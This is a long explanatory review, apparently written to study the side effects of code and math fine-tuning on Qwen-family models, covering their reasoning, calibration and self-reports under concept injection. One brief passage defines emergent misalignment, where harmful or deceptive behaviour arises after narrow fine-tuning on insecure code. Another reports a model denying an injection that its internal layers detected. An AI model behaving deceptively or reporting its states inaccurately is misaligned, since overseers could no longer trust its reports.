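# Whether code-heavy or math-heavy fine-tuning changes a language model's self-reports and other general abilities

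## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models write text by predicting it piece by piece. Most start out as generalists, and developers often train them further on mostly computer code or mostly mathematics to make them better at programming or math. The other effects of this training are less clear. It might change how well a model reasons about law or history, how closely its confidence matches its accuracy, what it outputs when asked about its internal state, and whether it stays well behaved.

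Two models from Alibaba's Qwen team give one reason to suspect such side effects. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is for chat, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct is for programming. Both descend from the general model Qwen2.5 and have 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets). In *introspection at scale*, the blogger ostegm tested them with concept injection, which means adding the activation pattern of a concept such as "fear" to a model's internal state and then asking the model whether it notices anything unusual. The chat model often refused to engage with the question, while the code model never refused and named the concept far more often. In *Same size, different mind*, the blogger bamdad also found a gap between the two models, but a much smaller one.

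Post-training means all training after the main pretraining run. The code model had gone through trillions of extra tokens (words or fragments of words) before its post-training began, so bamdad is wrong to describe the pair as the same in everything except post-training. Those extra tokens could also have caused the difference between the two models.

### From general model to specialist

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. The Qwen2.5 team used 18 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been specifically trained to answer questions. The domain mixture, meaning the shares of code, math, general text and other material in a training set, already matters at this stage, and every later stage has its own mixture.

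In continued pretraining, the developer trains a finished base model further on next-word prediction, using a new and usually specialised body of text. All the weights can change, and the amount of text can be very large.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works on a smaller scale, training the model to reproduce example answers to prompts. Here the mixture is the share of examples that concern code, math or ordinary conversation. Many developers follow SFT with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely than the worse one.

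Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts instead of on answers that someone else wrote. When the reward comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test for a program or a match with the known answer to a math problem, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes RLVR from training against a model of human preferences. The choice of questions determines the domain mixture, and RLVR favors questions with easily checked answers because a program can check a sum far more easily than an essay.

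Any of these stages can update all the weights or only a small add-on. The usual add-on is a low-rank adapter, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced to make fine-tuning cheaper. The developer freezes the original weight matrix $\theta_0$ and trains two thin matrices beside it. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), an input $x$ then produces

$$y = \theta_0 x + \theta_B \theta_A x$$

When $\theta_0$ is a $k \times d$ matrix, $\theta_B$ is $k \times r$ and $\theta_A$ is $r \times d$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than either $k$ or $d$. A square matrix 5,120 wide, the width of the 32B Qwen models, has about 26.2 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 163,840, or 0.6% as many. Developers usually start $\theta_B$ at zero so that the adapter changes nothing until training begins, and they can add the product $\theta_B\theta_A$ to $\theta_0$ after training.

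The choice of training method affects the side effects. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared adapters with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, using about 100,000 prompt-response pairs in one setting and about 20 billion tokens of raw text in the other. At the usual low ranks, adapters learned less than full fine-tuning and also forgot less. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* reports a later finding from Thinking Machines Lab that a well-configured adapter can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute. An adapter is therefore not always a weak intervention, but if a small one leaves an unrelated ability intact, that is poor evidence that continued pretraining on trillions of tokens would do the same.

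### How the Qwen team made its code and math models

*Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes in some detail how the code models were made. The team released models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (0.5B to 32B for short). It trained each on about 5.5 trillion further tokens, close to a third as many as Qwen2.5 itself was trained on. Qwen's model page for the 14B code model lists Qwen2.5-14B as its base.

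Most of the new text, 5.2 trillion tokens, came in a stage built around individual files, with 70% code, 20% general text and 10% math. About 300 billion tokens of long code samples from whole repositories followed. Code therefore made up roughly 3.9 trillion of the 5.5 trillion tokens, though ostegm, in a follow-up post, counts all 5.5 trillion as code. Besides predicting the next token, the model now also learned to fill in a missing middle from the code before and after it. The team added special tokens to mark the gap, the file boundaries and the repository name.

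The team chose its 70:20:10 mixture by training the 7B model on three different mixtures. Trained on code alone, the model scored 42.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across dozens of school and professional subjects, and 23.8 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. With the chosen mixture, it scored 62.9 and 64.5. Hui and colleagues write that this mixture beat even those with more code, which is true of the averages, but pure code scored slightly higher on the two coding measures they list (49.8 to 48.3 and 40.3 to 38.3). Adding text and math mainly protected the model's other abilities. Because the shares of text and math rose together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

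The team then did a separate round of instruction tuning, first on tens of millions of rough but varied examples and then on millions of better ones. It threw out most examples that contained no code, having found that too many of them hurt code generation. This may matter for the puzzle, because such a filter would tend to remove model answers about what an AI does or does not experience, which contain no code. The last step was DPO, with preferences that came partly from running the code and partly from another language model acting as judge.

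The team trained its math models differently, as *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes. The models come in three sizes, 1.5B, 7B and 72B, and also start from Qwen2.5 base models; Qwen's page for the 7B version lists Qwen2.5-7B. Continued pretraining used more than a trillion tokens of math-related web text, books, exam questions, code and synthetic problems. The report gives no percentages, so outsiders can't tell how much of this "math" corpus is code.

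The SFT data consisted of math problems alone: 2.5 million worked solutions in English and Chinese, plus a set in which the model could call a Python interpreter. Reinforcement learning followed on 66,000 problems, which the team chose because fine-tuned models got between two and five of eight attempts right. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The score was

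$$r = \sigma(0.5\, r_m) + (r_v - 1)$$

where $r_v$ is 1 if an automatic checker accepts the final answer and 0 if not, $r_m$ is the output of a learned reward model, and $\sigma$ squeezes that output into the range from 0 to 1. A correct answer therefore always scores above zero and an incorrect one below it, and the reward model only ranks answers within each camp. This is RLVR with a learned judge added.

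The chat version had no such continued pretraining, but its post-training was longer. The blog post *the introspection gap* (ostegm) summarises that post-training as SFT, then DPO, then a round of GRPO with rewards for harmlessness and other aims.

| | Chat version | Code version | Math version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes | 0.5B to 72B | 0.5B to 32B | 1.5B, 7B, 72B |
| Continued pretraining | none | 5.5 trillion tokens | over 1 trillion tokens |
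| Mixture of that text | not applicable | 70% code, 20% text, 10% math in the main stage, then long code samples | mathematical, shares unpublished |
| SFT examples | general | mostly with code | math only |
| After SFT | DPO, then GRPO | DPO | GRPO on math |

The term "code fine-tune" therefore covers several changes at once. The models in the chat and code columns differ in their training text, training objective, instruction data and type of preference training, and the code model lacks a round of reinforcement learning that the chat model had. Any of these differences could explain why one model refuses a question and the other does not. ostegm suspects the extra GRPO stage, but did not test this directly.

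### Four outcomes

Far-domain reasoning is performance on tasks unlike those in the fine-tuning data. It is the easiest of the outcomes to measure, because tests such as MMLU score it. Which tasks are different enough to count is a matter of judgement, but mathematics is much closer to code than contract law is.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts $N$ answers into $M$ groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's size $n_m$:

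$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\right|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, which fall into three groups.

| Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.15. The model is underconfident in the top row and overconfident in the other two, and these errors do not cancel because the formula ignores the sign of each gap. Comparing overall confidence (0.69) with overall accuracy (0.58) would give a gap of only 0.11.

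Confidence can be a number the model states or a probability taken from its output, and the two may disagree. Tu and colleagues use both. ECE covers only the questions a model answers. Abstention means declining to answer when the model does not know or the question has no answer, so a model that abstains is scored on an easier set of questions than one that attempts everything. A fair comparison therefore needs either the abstention rate as well or a set of questions that both models attempted.

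A self-report is what a model outputs about its own states, knowledge or tendencies, whether or not it is accurate. Self-modeling is the ability to represent and predict its own states and behaviour. A model can give accurate self-reports without self-modeling, or model itself well and still report inaccurately, although people often treat self-reports as a readout of self-modeling.

The code model from the opening puzzle is an example of self-modeling without self-report. *Latent Introspection* (2026) used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct as its main model, injected concepts into the stored record of earlier text, and removed the injection before the question was asked. In its sampled answers, the model denied that anything had happened. But the logit lens, a method that translates a layer's activations into the words they make most likely, showed clear signs of detection in the intermediate layers,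 which faded in the final layers. The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. Including accurate information about how introspection in AI might work raised sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, with 0.6% more false positives.

A self-report can also go beyond what the model has represented. Mahowald (2026) found that large open models could detect an anomaly without reliably identifying it, and that they guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". Even a correct "yes" may be weak evidence of detection. In tests on 14 open-weight models, *Introspection or entropy* traced the shifts between "yes" and "no" under injection to how confident the model already was in its answer to that prompt. If that is the mechanism, an injection can push an undecided model towards "yes" without the model detecting anything. So when a fine-tune changes self-reports, it may have changed self-modeling,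 how readily the model talks about internal states, or its bias towards one answer.

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful or deceptive behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow, flawed task, such as writing insecure code. To attribute this behaviour to the flaw rather than to the coding, researchers need a benign control, which is a second model fine-tuned on the same kind of prompts but with acceptable answers.

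### Average effects and effects that change with size

Both specialist series come in several sizes, and a side effect in a small model may shrink, grow or reverse in a large one. A simple regression separates the possibilities:

$$Y = a + b \cdot D + c \cdot S + d \cdot D \cdot S$$

$Y$ is the outcome, such as a score in points. $D$ is 1 for the domain-tuned version and 0 for the general one. $S$ is model size, usually on a logarithmic scale, with zero at the average of the sizes tested. $a$ is the general model's expected score at that average size, and $c$ is how much its expected score changes with each one-unit increase in $S$.

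The coefficient $b$ is the main effect, which is the average difference that domain tuning makes across the sizes tested. The coefficient $d$ is the interaction with scale, which is how much that difference changes with each step up in scale. At any given size, the predicted difference is $b + d \cdot S$.

Suppose $S$ codes three model sizes as −1, 0 and 1. With $b = 10$ and $d = 0$, domain tuning adds 10 points at every size. With $b = 10$ and $d = -10$, it adds 20 points to the small model, 10 to the middle one and nothing to the largest. With $b = 0$ and $d = 10$, it lowers the small model's score by 10 points and raises the largest model's by 10, so the average change is zero and hides both effects. The meaning of $b$ also depends on which size is coded as zero. If $S$ is the raw number of parameters, $b$ is the effect for a model with zero parameters, which no real model has.

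Interactions of this kind do occur. Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) tested how prompting Qwen2.5-Coder to reason step by step affects its code generation. At 1.5B, the prompt raised the base model's score by 13.4 percentage points and lowered the instruction-tuned version's by 15.2. This reversal did not appear at 7B. A study with no models larger than 1.5B would have reported a large effect without evidence that it depended on size. In this example $D$ would mark instruction tuning rather than a domain, but the same risk applies to studies of domain fine-tuning.

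The two 32B models in the opening puzzle have the same value of $S$, so comparing them gives only the sum $b + d \cdot S$, not $b$ and $d$ separately. The Qwen2.5 family allows comparisons at more sizes. It has both code and chat versions at six sizes and both math and chat versions at three, but all three versions exist only at 1.5B and 7B. However many sizes a study covers, $D$ still represents every difference between two columns of the recipe table.

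## Code training and reasoning outside code

Developers also train general-purpose models on code. Meta, for example, raised the share of code from 4.5% of the pretraining mixture for Llama 2 to 17% for Llama 3 (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025, *To Code, or Not to Code?*). One common motive is the belief that code teaches reasoning in general, because a program spells out a procedure step by step and has to be consistent to run. According to *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024), Yao Fu and Tushar Khot speculated in 2022 that code explained part of the progress between two series of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Comparing finished models could not settle whether code improves reasoning, because their makers often keep the training data private and change several things at once, so researchers had to train models on known mixtures.

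### The early pretraining experiments

*At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compares two mostly Chinese-language models with 2.6 billion parameters. One was trained on about 100 gigabytes of text, the other on a similar body of text plus about 50 gigabytes of Python. The model trained with code scored higher on all four non-coding reasoning tests: 36.12 versus 32.24 on analogies, 28.70 versus 27.00 on legal exam questions, 46.06 versus 45.93 on science, and 40.90 versus 36.36 on logic. All the logic scores in the paper are multiples of 1/22, so the difference in logic is probably a single question. On a reading-comprehension test, the code-trained model's answers overlapped less with the correct ones, scoring 8.73 versus 15.29.

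Even the larger gains are hard to attribute to code, because the model with code also had more training. Petty and colleagues put its training at roughly 42 billion tokens, compared with 26.5 billion for the model without code, and note that the models also differed in architecture and optimizer settings. When Ma and colleagues added code during instruction tuning instead, the 2.6B model gained 0.9 points on law but lost 1.0 on science and 1.8 on analogies, compared with text-only tuning. They concluded that code helps general reasoning mainly in pretraining.

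Aryabumi and colleagues at Cohere trained six models of 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, varying only the share of code from none to all. Natural-language reasoning was best at 25% code, a relative gain of 3.4% over no code. It held up until code reached 75% of the data, then fell sharply, ending 18.3% below the text-only model at 100%. World knowledge fell as soon as code was added, by 3.4% at 25% code, 31% at 75% and 86% at 100%. A larger reasoning gain, the paper's headline 8.2%, came from training first on half code and half text and then on mostly text. This also improved world knowledge by about 4%, so the order of the data matters as well as the share of code.

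With a fixed budget, however, every token of code displaces a token of text. A loss of knowledge could come from the missing text and not from the code. Petty and colleagues therefore ran two versions of the experiment with models of 374 million parameters. In the "competitive" version the total stayed at 132 billion tokens. In the "additive" version the text stayed at 132 billion tokens and code came on top, so that a mixture with code share $m$ had

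$$N_{\text{total}} = \frac{N_{\text{text}}}{1-m}$$

tokens, or twice as many at $m = 0.5$. They also trained text-only models with the same larger totals, and repeated each mixture with five random seeds.

Training on code improved scores on tasks whose output resembles code. On the harder part of a test of translating sentences into logical formulas, the fitted line rises by 14.7 points between no code and all code in the competitive version, and by 16.5 points in the additive version. Better formatting does not explain this gain, since code hardly affected how often the brackets balanced. Multi-digit arithmetic also improved, but in the competitive version it peaked at 40% to 50% code. Scores fell on turning active sentences into passive ones, finding the shared meaning of word parts, understanding implied answers in conversation, and general knowledge, such as how many legs a horse has.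 These scores also fell in the additive version, where the models with code had read as much text as the model without it.

Petty and colleagues then tested whether code helps on balance across BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. They fitted a slope of score against code share for each task and compared these slopes with those from randomly shuffled code shares. For multiple-choice tasks in the competitive version, code significantly widened the spread of slopes (p = 0.0002) and raised the upper quartile (p = 0.006), but did not significantly change the average. They nonetheless describe code as an improvement in aggregate, which is more than this test supports. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports similarly mixed results at code shares of 25%, 35% and 45%. More code correlated with better scores on a science test and a social-reasoning test and with worse scores on physical reasoning,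 though correlations over three shares are weak evidence.

### Fine-tuning on code answers or text answers

Most specialist training starts from a finished model, so studies of pretraining from scratch are an imperfect guide to its effects. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 14 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from five families (Qwen3, Llama 3, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and SmolLM2). They ran 3,331 experiments across all variants of the data.

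The researchers built two instruction sets of 120,000 examples each. For the code set, they collected language-independent programming tasks and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer them in ten programming languages, with 12,000 examples per language. The text set came from an existing instruction corpus with the coding examples removed. They call the sets parallel, but the two match only in size and format, since the tasks and the origin of the answers differ.

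Each model had four versions: one with no fine-tuning, one fine-tuned only on code, one only on text, and one on an even mixture of the two. The code-only or mixed version scored highest on 64% of the natural-language tasks, which covered common sense, science, logic, general knowledge and instruction following. The figure was 86% for math and code understanding together, and 100% for code generation. In another test on two small Qwen3 models, larger shares of code generally raised scores, and math scores were the most sensitive to the share of code.

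The 64% is only 14 points above chance, since two of the four conditions contain code and picking winners at random would give 50%. One of those two conditions is also half text. The result is compatible with a modest benefit from code and gives good reason to doubt that code tuning at this scale does general harm. It does not establish that code alone beats text alone on language tasks. The code-generation result has a different weakness, because GPT-4o-mini both wrote the training answers and graded the output.

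Waheed and colleagues then damaged or rewrote the code answers in a dozen or so ways to find which property of code mattered. One variant replaced every variable and function name with a placeholder such as "var_1". The program still runs, but a name like "counter" no longer hints at its purpose. Others removed, shuffled or rewrote the comments, or swapped keywords such as "if" for nonsense words. Nearly all of these changes, which they call semantic, lowered scores somewhat. Changes they call structural, such as deleting whitespace or translating the program into an invented language, lowered scores more, especially in math and code. The gap tended to grow with model size. They infer that models learn more from the layout and organisation of code than from the meaning of its words.

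Other rewrites kept the logic of the program and dropped the syntax. Models trained on pseudocode, which states the steps in a loose programming style, or on flowcharts often did as well as models trained on real code, or better, on everything except code generation. Both formats are much shorter than the original code, so a model can get whatever benefit there is without runnable code and with fewer tokens. Numbered steps in plain English generally gave the worst results even though they described the same procedure, which counts against the idea that any step-by-step explanation would work.

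The most surprising result came from training on code with misleading comments, which often reduced performance only slightly and sometimes worked better than milder edits. GPT-4o-mini added these comments to working programs, and they either contradicted the code or discussed unrelated topics such as astrology and baking. Waheed and colleagues suggest that models learn surface regularities that remain despite the noise. Another possible explanation is that the models already had most of the tested ability before fine-tuning, so the content of the examples made little difference.

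The contrast between structure and meaning is not clear-cut. Pseudocode and flowcharts count as structural edits but did little or no harm outside code generation, so the other structural edits must account for much of the group's average loss. Structural edits also rewrite most of an answer, while an edit to the comments may change only a few lines. In Python, indentation is part of the program, so deleting whitespace can destroy the logic as well as the layout.

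*How Code Helps Different Tasks?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used much less data, training low-rank adapters for six instruction-tuned models on the same 1,706 Python examples. The average score on five question-answering tests in science, finance, law and medicine rose for all six models, by 0.6 to 2.9 points. Math improved for four models but, surprisingly, coding improved for only three. Qwen3-4B gained 1.4 points in math and lost 6.5 in coding.

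They also trained models separately on each of ten kinds of program, such as dynamic programming, sorting and string parsing. All 60 combinations of model and program type raised the question-answering average. Because ten quite different kinds of code had the same effect, the cause is more likely to be something they share, possibly practice at giving a direct answer, than any particular computation. Only 45 of the 60 gains remained in a second, single-seed check that left out two science tests. No control model was tuned on ordinary text, so the same number of text examples might have raised the average as much.

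### Removing pure code from pretraining

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) come close to the opposite conclusion in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*. They assembled about 10 trillion tokens and sorted them into seven domains: web text, code, mixed code and language, math, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text. They used data from this pool to pretrain mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks.

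They define code narrowly, as standalone programs, mainly from GitHub, without comments or explanations. They put notebooks, question-and-answer pages and other material that mixes code with prose into a domain called Code-NL, which they kept in every run. They then trained one model on everything and another without the standalone code, raising the shares of the other domains proportionally to replace it.

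The model trained with pure code was much better at programming and worse at several other things. Its math benchmark scores were 14.38% lower on average in relative terms, but the change varied greatly between tests.

| Math benchmark | Score with pure code, relative to the model without it |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | +0.4% |
| CMath | −3% |
| MathBench | −10.23% |
| CollegeMath | −12.48% |
| MATH | −22.64% |
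| OlympiadBench | −47.16% |
| Minerva-Math | −71.53% |

Scores on two common-sense tests, PIQA and HellaSwag, fell by just over 2%. Removing the math data instead showed that the data had raised scores on competitive programming (by 37.11% on Codeforces problems) but lowered them by 17.30% on a test of predicting what a program does.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with four other models and report the same pattern. The math average does change in the same direction, but often not by the same amount. The models trained without pure code lead by 1.3 to 5.0 points on that average, and the largest gap, in the 1B model, shrinks to about 1.2 when recalculated from the listed benchmark scores. On OlympiadBench, the models trained with pure code score higher in all four cases. The table also lists identical overall scores for two different models in every category except math, which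 looks like a copying error. The drop on MATH-style problems is more consistent, appearing in all four models.

What the experiment measures is the cost of spending tokens on code. If code has share $p_c$ of the mixture and another domain has share $p_j$, removing the code raises that domain's share to

$$p_j' = \frac{p_j}{1-p_c}$$

When code makes up 20% of the training data, removing it increases every other domain by a quarter, so the model without code trained on more math. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their result as a substitution effect under a fixed budget. The 14.38% therefore does not show that code damages mathematical ability.

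They also suggest that earlier studies found gains because those studies counted mixed material as code. Aryabumi and colleagues did include markup languages such as HTML and Markdown, and their results partly support this explanation. In models trained only on code, replacing 15% of it with GitHub issues, Stack Exchange threads and notebooks raised natural-language reasoning by 6.3%, and replacing 20% with markup raised it by 2.8%. Petty and colleagues, who left comments in their code, also suspected that pairing code with a description of what it does might matter. But the best replacement Aryabumi and colleagues found was a small amount of synthetic, formally verified Python problems, which raised reasoning by 9%. These problems sound closer to pure code, so their benefit suggests that quality matters as well as mixing.

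Zhao and colleagues tested a related idea rather than removing the mixed domain, which would have been the direct test. They trained a simple classifier to tell code from ordinary text, then used it to select the math passages that most resembled code in form. These tend to have explicit subgoals, indented derivations and checks. Replacing part of the ordinary math data with such passages, while keeping the total amount of math the same, raised math scores by 17.56% on average and lowered coding scores by about 1%. GSM8K scores fell by 6.29%, so the gain was confined to harder problems. This is good evidence that structured reasoning can help without any code. But the selected passages were also about five times as long as the ordinary ones and had more steps per derivation, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from structure itself.

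### Why the results differ

The studies mostly answer different questions.

| Study | Stage | What counts as code | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | pretraining | Python files | less training, text only |
| Aryabumi and colleagues | pretraining | programs, markup, some mixed material | text, same number of tokens |
| Petty and colleagues | pretraining | GitHub files with comments | text, with total or text held fixed |
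| Waheed and colleagues | fine-tuning | code answers to English tasks | no tuning, or text answers |
| Yu and colleagues | fine-tuning | Python answers to tasks | no tuning |
| Zhao and colleagues | pretraining | standalone programs without comments | all other domains scaled up |

The stage at which code is added matters because a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, where code can displace other text that supplies that knowledge. A fine-tune on 120,000 examples comes after the model has been trained on trillions of tokens, so it displaces none of that text, though it can still cause some forgetting.

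In the fine-tuning data of Waheed and colleagues, each program answers a task written in English, and many of the programs have comments. Much of this data would probably count as mixed material under Zhao and colleagues' definitions, and they credit mixed material with the earlier gains. Such examples could help even if programs alone help little or not at all.

The two papers differ most in what they compare. Waheed and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning on code works better than fine-tuning on text or not fine-tuning at all, while Zhao and colleagues asked whether code is a better use of pretraining tokens than a blend that includes more math. Code can improve on text or no fine-tuning and still be a worse use of pretraining tokens than the blend. The papers seem to disagree about math, but on GSM8K, which both used, Zhao and colleagues found almost no effect.

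Qwen2.5-Coder falls between these cases because its training started from a finished model, like a fine-tune, but ran at the scale of pretraining. In the Qwen team's trials, models trained on code alone scored much lower on MMLU than models trained on code, text and math. This fits the view that the loss of general ability depends heavily on what data the code replaces.

### A reasoning test on programs themselves

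If code training taught abstract reasoning, it should improve reasoning about programs. *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TF-Bench, a benchmark for this kind of reasoning. Its 188 tasks use functions from the standard library of Haskell, a programming language whose types follow a formal logic called System F.

A function's type specifies what it takes in and what it returns. For example, Haskell's `map` applies a function to every item in a list. Its type, `(a -> b) -> [a] -> [b]`, means that it takes a function from a to b and a list of a's, and returns a list of b's. In each task, the model gets a function's code and the types of everything the code calls, and must deduce the function's type. A compiler can check the answer. A second version of the benchmark replaces all meaningful names with labels such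 as "T1" and "f1", so that a model cannot rely on familiar words.

He and colleagues compared general models with released versions that had further training on code or math.

| Further training | Model pair | Change with names (points) | Change without names (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Gemma 7B | +4.25 | +4.78 |
| Code | DeepSeek-V2 16B | +25.53 | +7.98 |
| Code | DeepSeek-V2 236B | +42.55 | +25.53 |
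| Code | Mistral 22B | +2.13 | −8.51 |
| Code | Qwen2.5 1.5B | +6.38 | +2.13 |
| Code | Qwen2.5 7B | −4.79 | 0.00 |
| Code | Qwen2.5, largest pair | +7.98 | −4.26 |
| Math | Mistral 7B | +2.13 | +7.44 |
| Math | Qwen2 7B | +2.66 | +7.45 |
| Math | Qwen2 72B | +7.45 | +11.70 |

Most code versions improved, the DeepSeek ones greatly. But Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 65.96% to 61.17%, and two other code versions did worse once the names were removed. All three math versions improved on both tests, especially the one without names. He et al. conclude that code training encourages models to rely on names, while math training may strengthen deduction itself.

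The losses are small in absolute terms. A loss of 4.79 points is nine of the 188 tasks. The contrast between code and math is also weaker than it looks, because no general model in the table has both a code version and a math version. The math versions come from Mistral 7B and Qwen2, and the code versions from Mistral 22B, Qwen2.5 and others. Part of the difference could come from the starting models or from the rest of each developer's training recipe, and a regression over more released pairs would not fully rule this out. A cleaner test would fine-tune copies of one model on either code or math reasoning traces and keep everything else the same.

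## Math-only training and general ability

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether gains in math carry over to other tasks. They compared more than 20 open-weight models, then trained copies of one model on the same math problems by two methods.

The study used 12 benchmarks in three groups. The math group has two years of AIME (a hard American school competition), MATH500 and OlympiadBench. The "other reasoning" group has GPQA (graduate-level science), LiveCodeBench (programming), ACPBench (planning) and HeadQA (exams for healthcare specialists). The "non-reasoning" group has CoQA (conversational questions about a passage), MC-TACO (common sense about time), IFEval (instructions that a program can check) and HaluEval (spotting made-up information). All 12 measure accuracy, not calibration or abstention.

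### Released models

Training method predicted the results better than model size or family did. On the non-reasoning tasks, all nine models trained with supervised fine-tuning did worse on average than the models they started from, while five of the six trained with reinforcement learning did better.

However, seven of the nine SFT models began as instruction-tuned models, which have more instruction-following ability to lose, while all six reinforcement-learning models began as base models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 80.0 on IFEval, and OpenThinker2-7B, an SFT model built on it, scores 47.7. The Qwen2.5-7B base model scores 47.4, and SimpleRL-7B, which adds reinforcement learning, scores 48.4. OpenThinker2-7B therefore counts as a large loss and SimpleRL-7B as a small gain, although their final scores are nearly the same. The models' training data also differed, and some of it was not math.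 The General-Reasoner data, for example, includes chemistry and business.

Huan and colleagues also tested the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which differ by the Qwen team's continued pretraining on mathematical text, but they do not discuss how the two compare. The math version's average is higher on math (24.9 versus 18.9), about the same on other reasoning (28.8 versus 27.6) and much lower on non-reasoning tasks (21.1 versus 31.8). It does better at programming and planning and worse on science and healthcare exams. Some of the gap may reflect the form of the answers, since both are base models. Still, the comparison is direct evidence that training on a large amount of math text can weaken some of a model's other abilities.

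### One model trained in two ways

For the controlled experiment, Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 math problems. For SFT, they generated solutions with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and kept only those with correct final answers. They trained one SFT version on solutions from the larger model's "thinking" mode, which explores and checks ideas at length before answering, and another on shorter solutions from its non-thinking mode. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, with 16 attempts per problem and a reward for correct answers. Both methods ran for about 140 steps.

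| Test | Base | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Math average** | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPQA | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| **Other reasoning average** | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
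| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| **Non-reasoning average** | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

The averages in this table are calculated from the individual scores. The paper gives an average of 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0. The 60.0 is probably a misprint, since the paper also lists a lead over SFT of only 5.1 points. Most of that lead comes from programming.

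SFT with thinking lowered the average score on non-reasoning tasks from 45.7 to 21.1, while reinforcement learning raised it to 53.2. CoQA alone accounts for 60% of that rise, and IFEval barely changed, so the evidence that reinforcement learning preserved general ability is stronger than the evidence that it improved it.

The SFT losses may also come partly from the form of the model's answers. HaluEval asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 2.3% suggests that the model rarely gave a usable answer. In one example from the paper, the prompt asked for a resignation email and told the model to begin by repeating the request word for word. The SFT model instead began by reasoning about the task, continued for thousands of tokens without making progress, and never wrote the email. A user would count that as a real failure, but it does not mean that the model had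 lost the ability to write the email.

### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues summarise such results with a Transferability Index. For each group of benchmarks $g$, they average the relative changes from the base model's scores, then divide by the same average for math:

$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b \in B_g}\frac{R_b^{\text{model}} - R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}}, \qquad \mathrm{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

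Here $B_g$ is the set of benchmarks in the group and $R_b$ is the score on benchmark $b$. A positive index means the other group improved along with math.

For example, SFT with thinking changed scores on the non-reasoning tasks by −83%, −44%, −39% and −94%, an average of −64.8%. It changed math scores by +300%, +298%, +41% and −10%, an average of +157.0%. The index is therefore 100 × (−0.648 / 1.570), or about −41.2, as the paper reports.

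Relative changes give great weight to any test on which the base model scored badly. SFT with thinking raised the ACPBench score from 10.7 to 68.6 (+541%), while the other three scores in the group changed by +31%, −26% and −7%. Excluding ACPBench lowers the index for other reasoning from 85.7 to −0.5 for SFT and from 83.9 to 15.0 for reinforcement learning. The paper gives the two full indices as 68.6 and 79.6, but the 68.6 may be a copying error, since it is also the SFT model's ACPBench score. A base score of 10.7 on a multiple-choice test is probably worse than guessing, so part of the ACPBench gain may come from answering in the expected format.

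The plain averages are a better guide than the index, partly because the index divides by the math gain. SFT without thinking lowered the non-reasoning average less than SFT with thinking did, but its index is far worse, at −250.2, because its math scores hardly improved. The formula also fails when a base score is zero, as it is for Llama-3.1-8B on both AIME tests.

### Drift from the original model

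Huan and colleagues explain the difference between the methods by how far each moves the model from its starting point. They measure this drift first in the model's output, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

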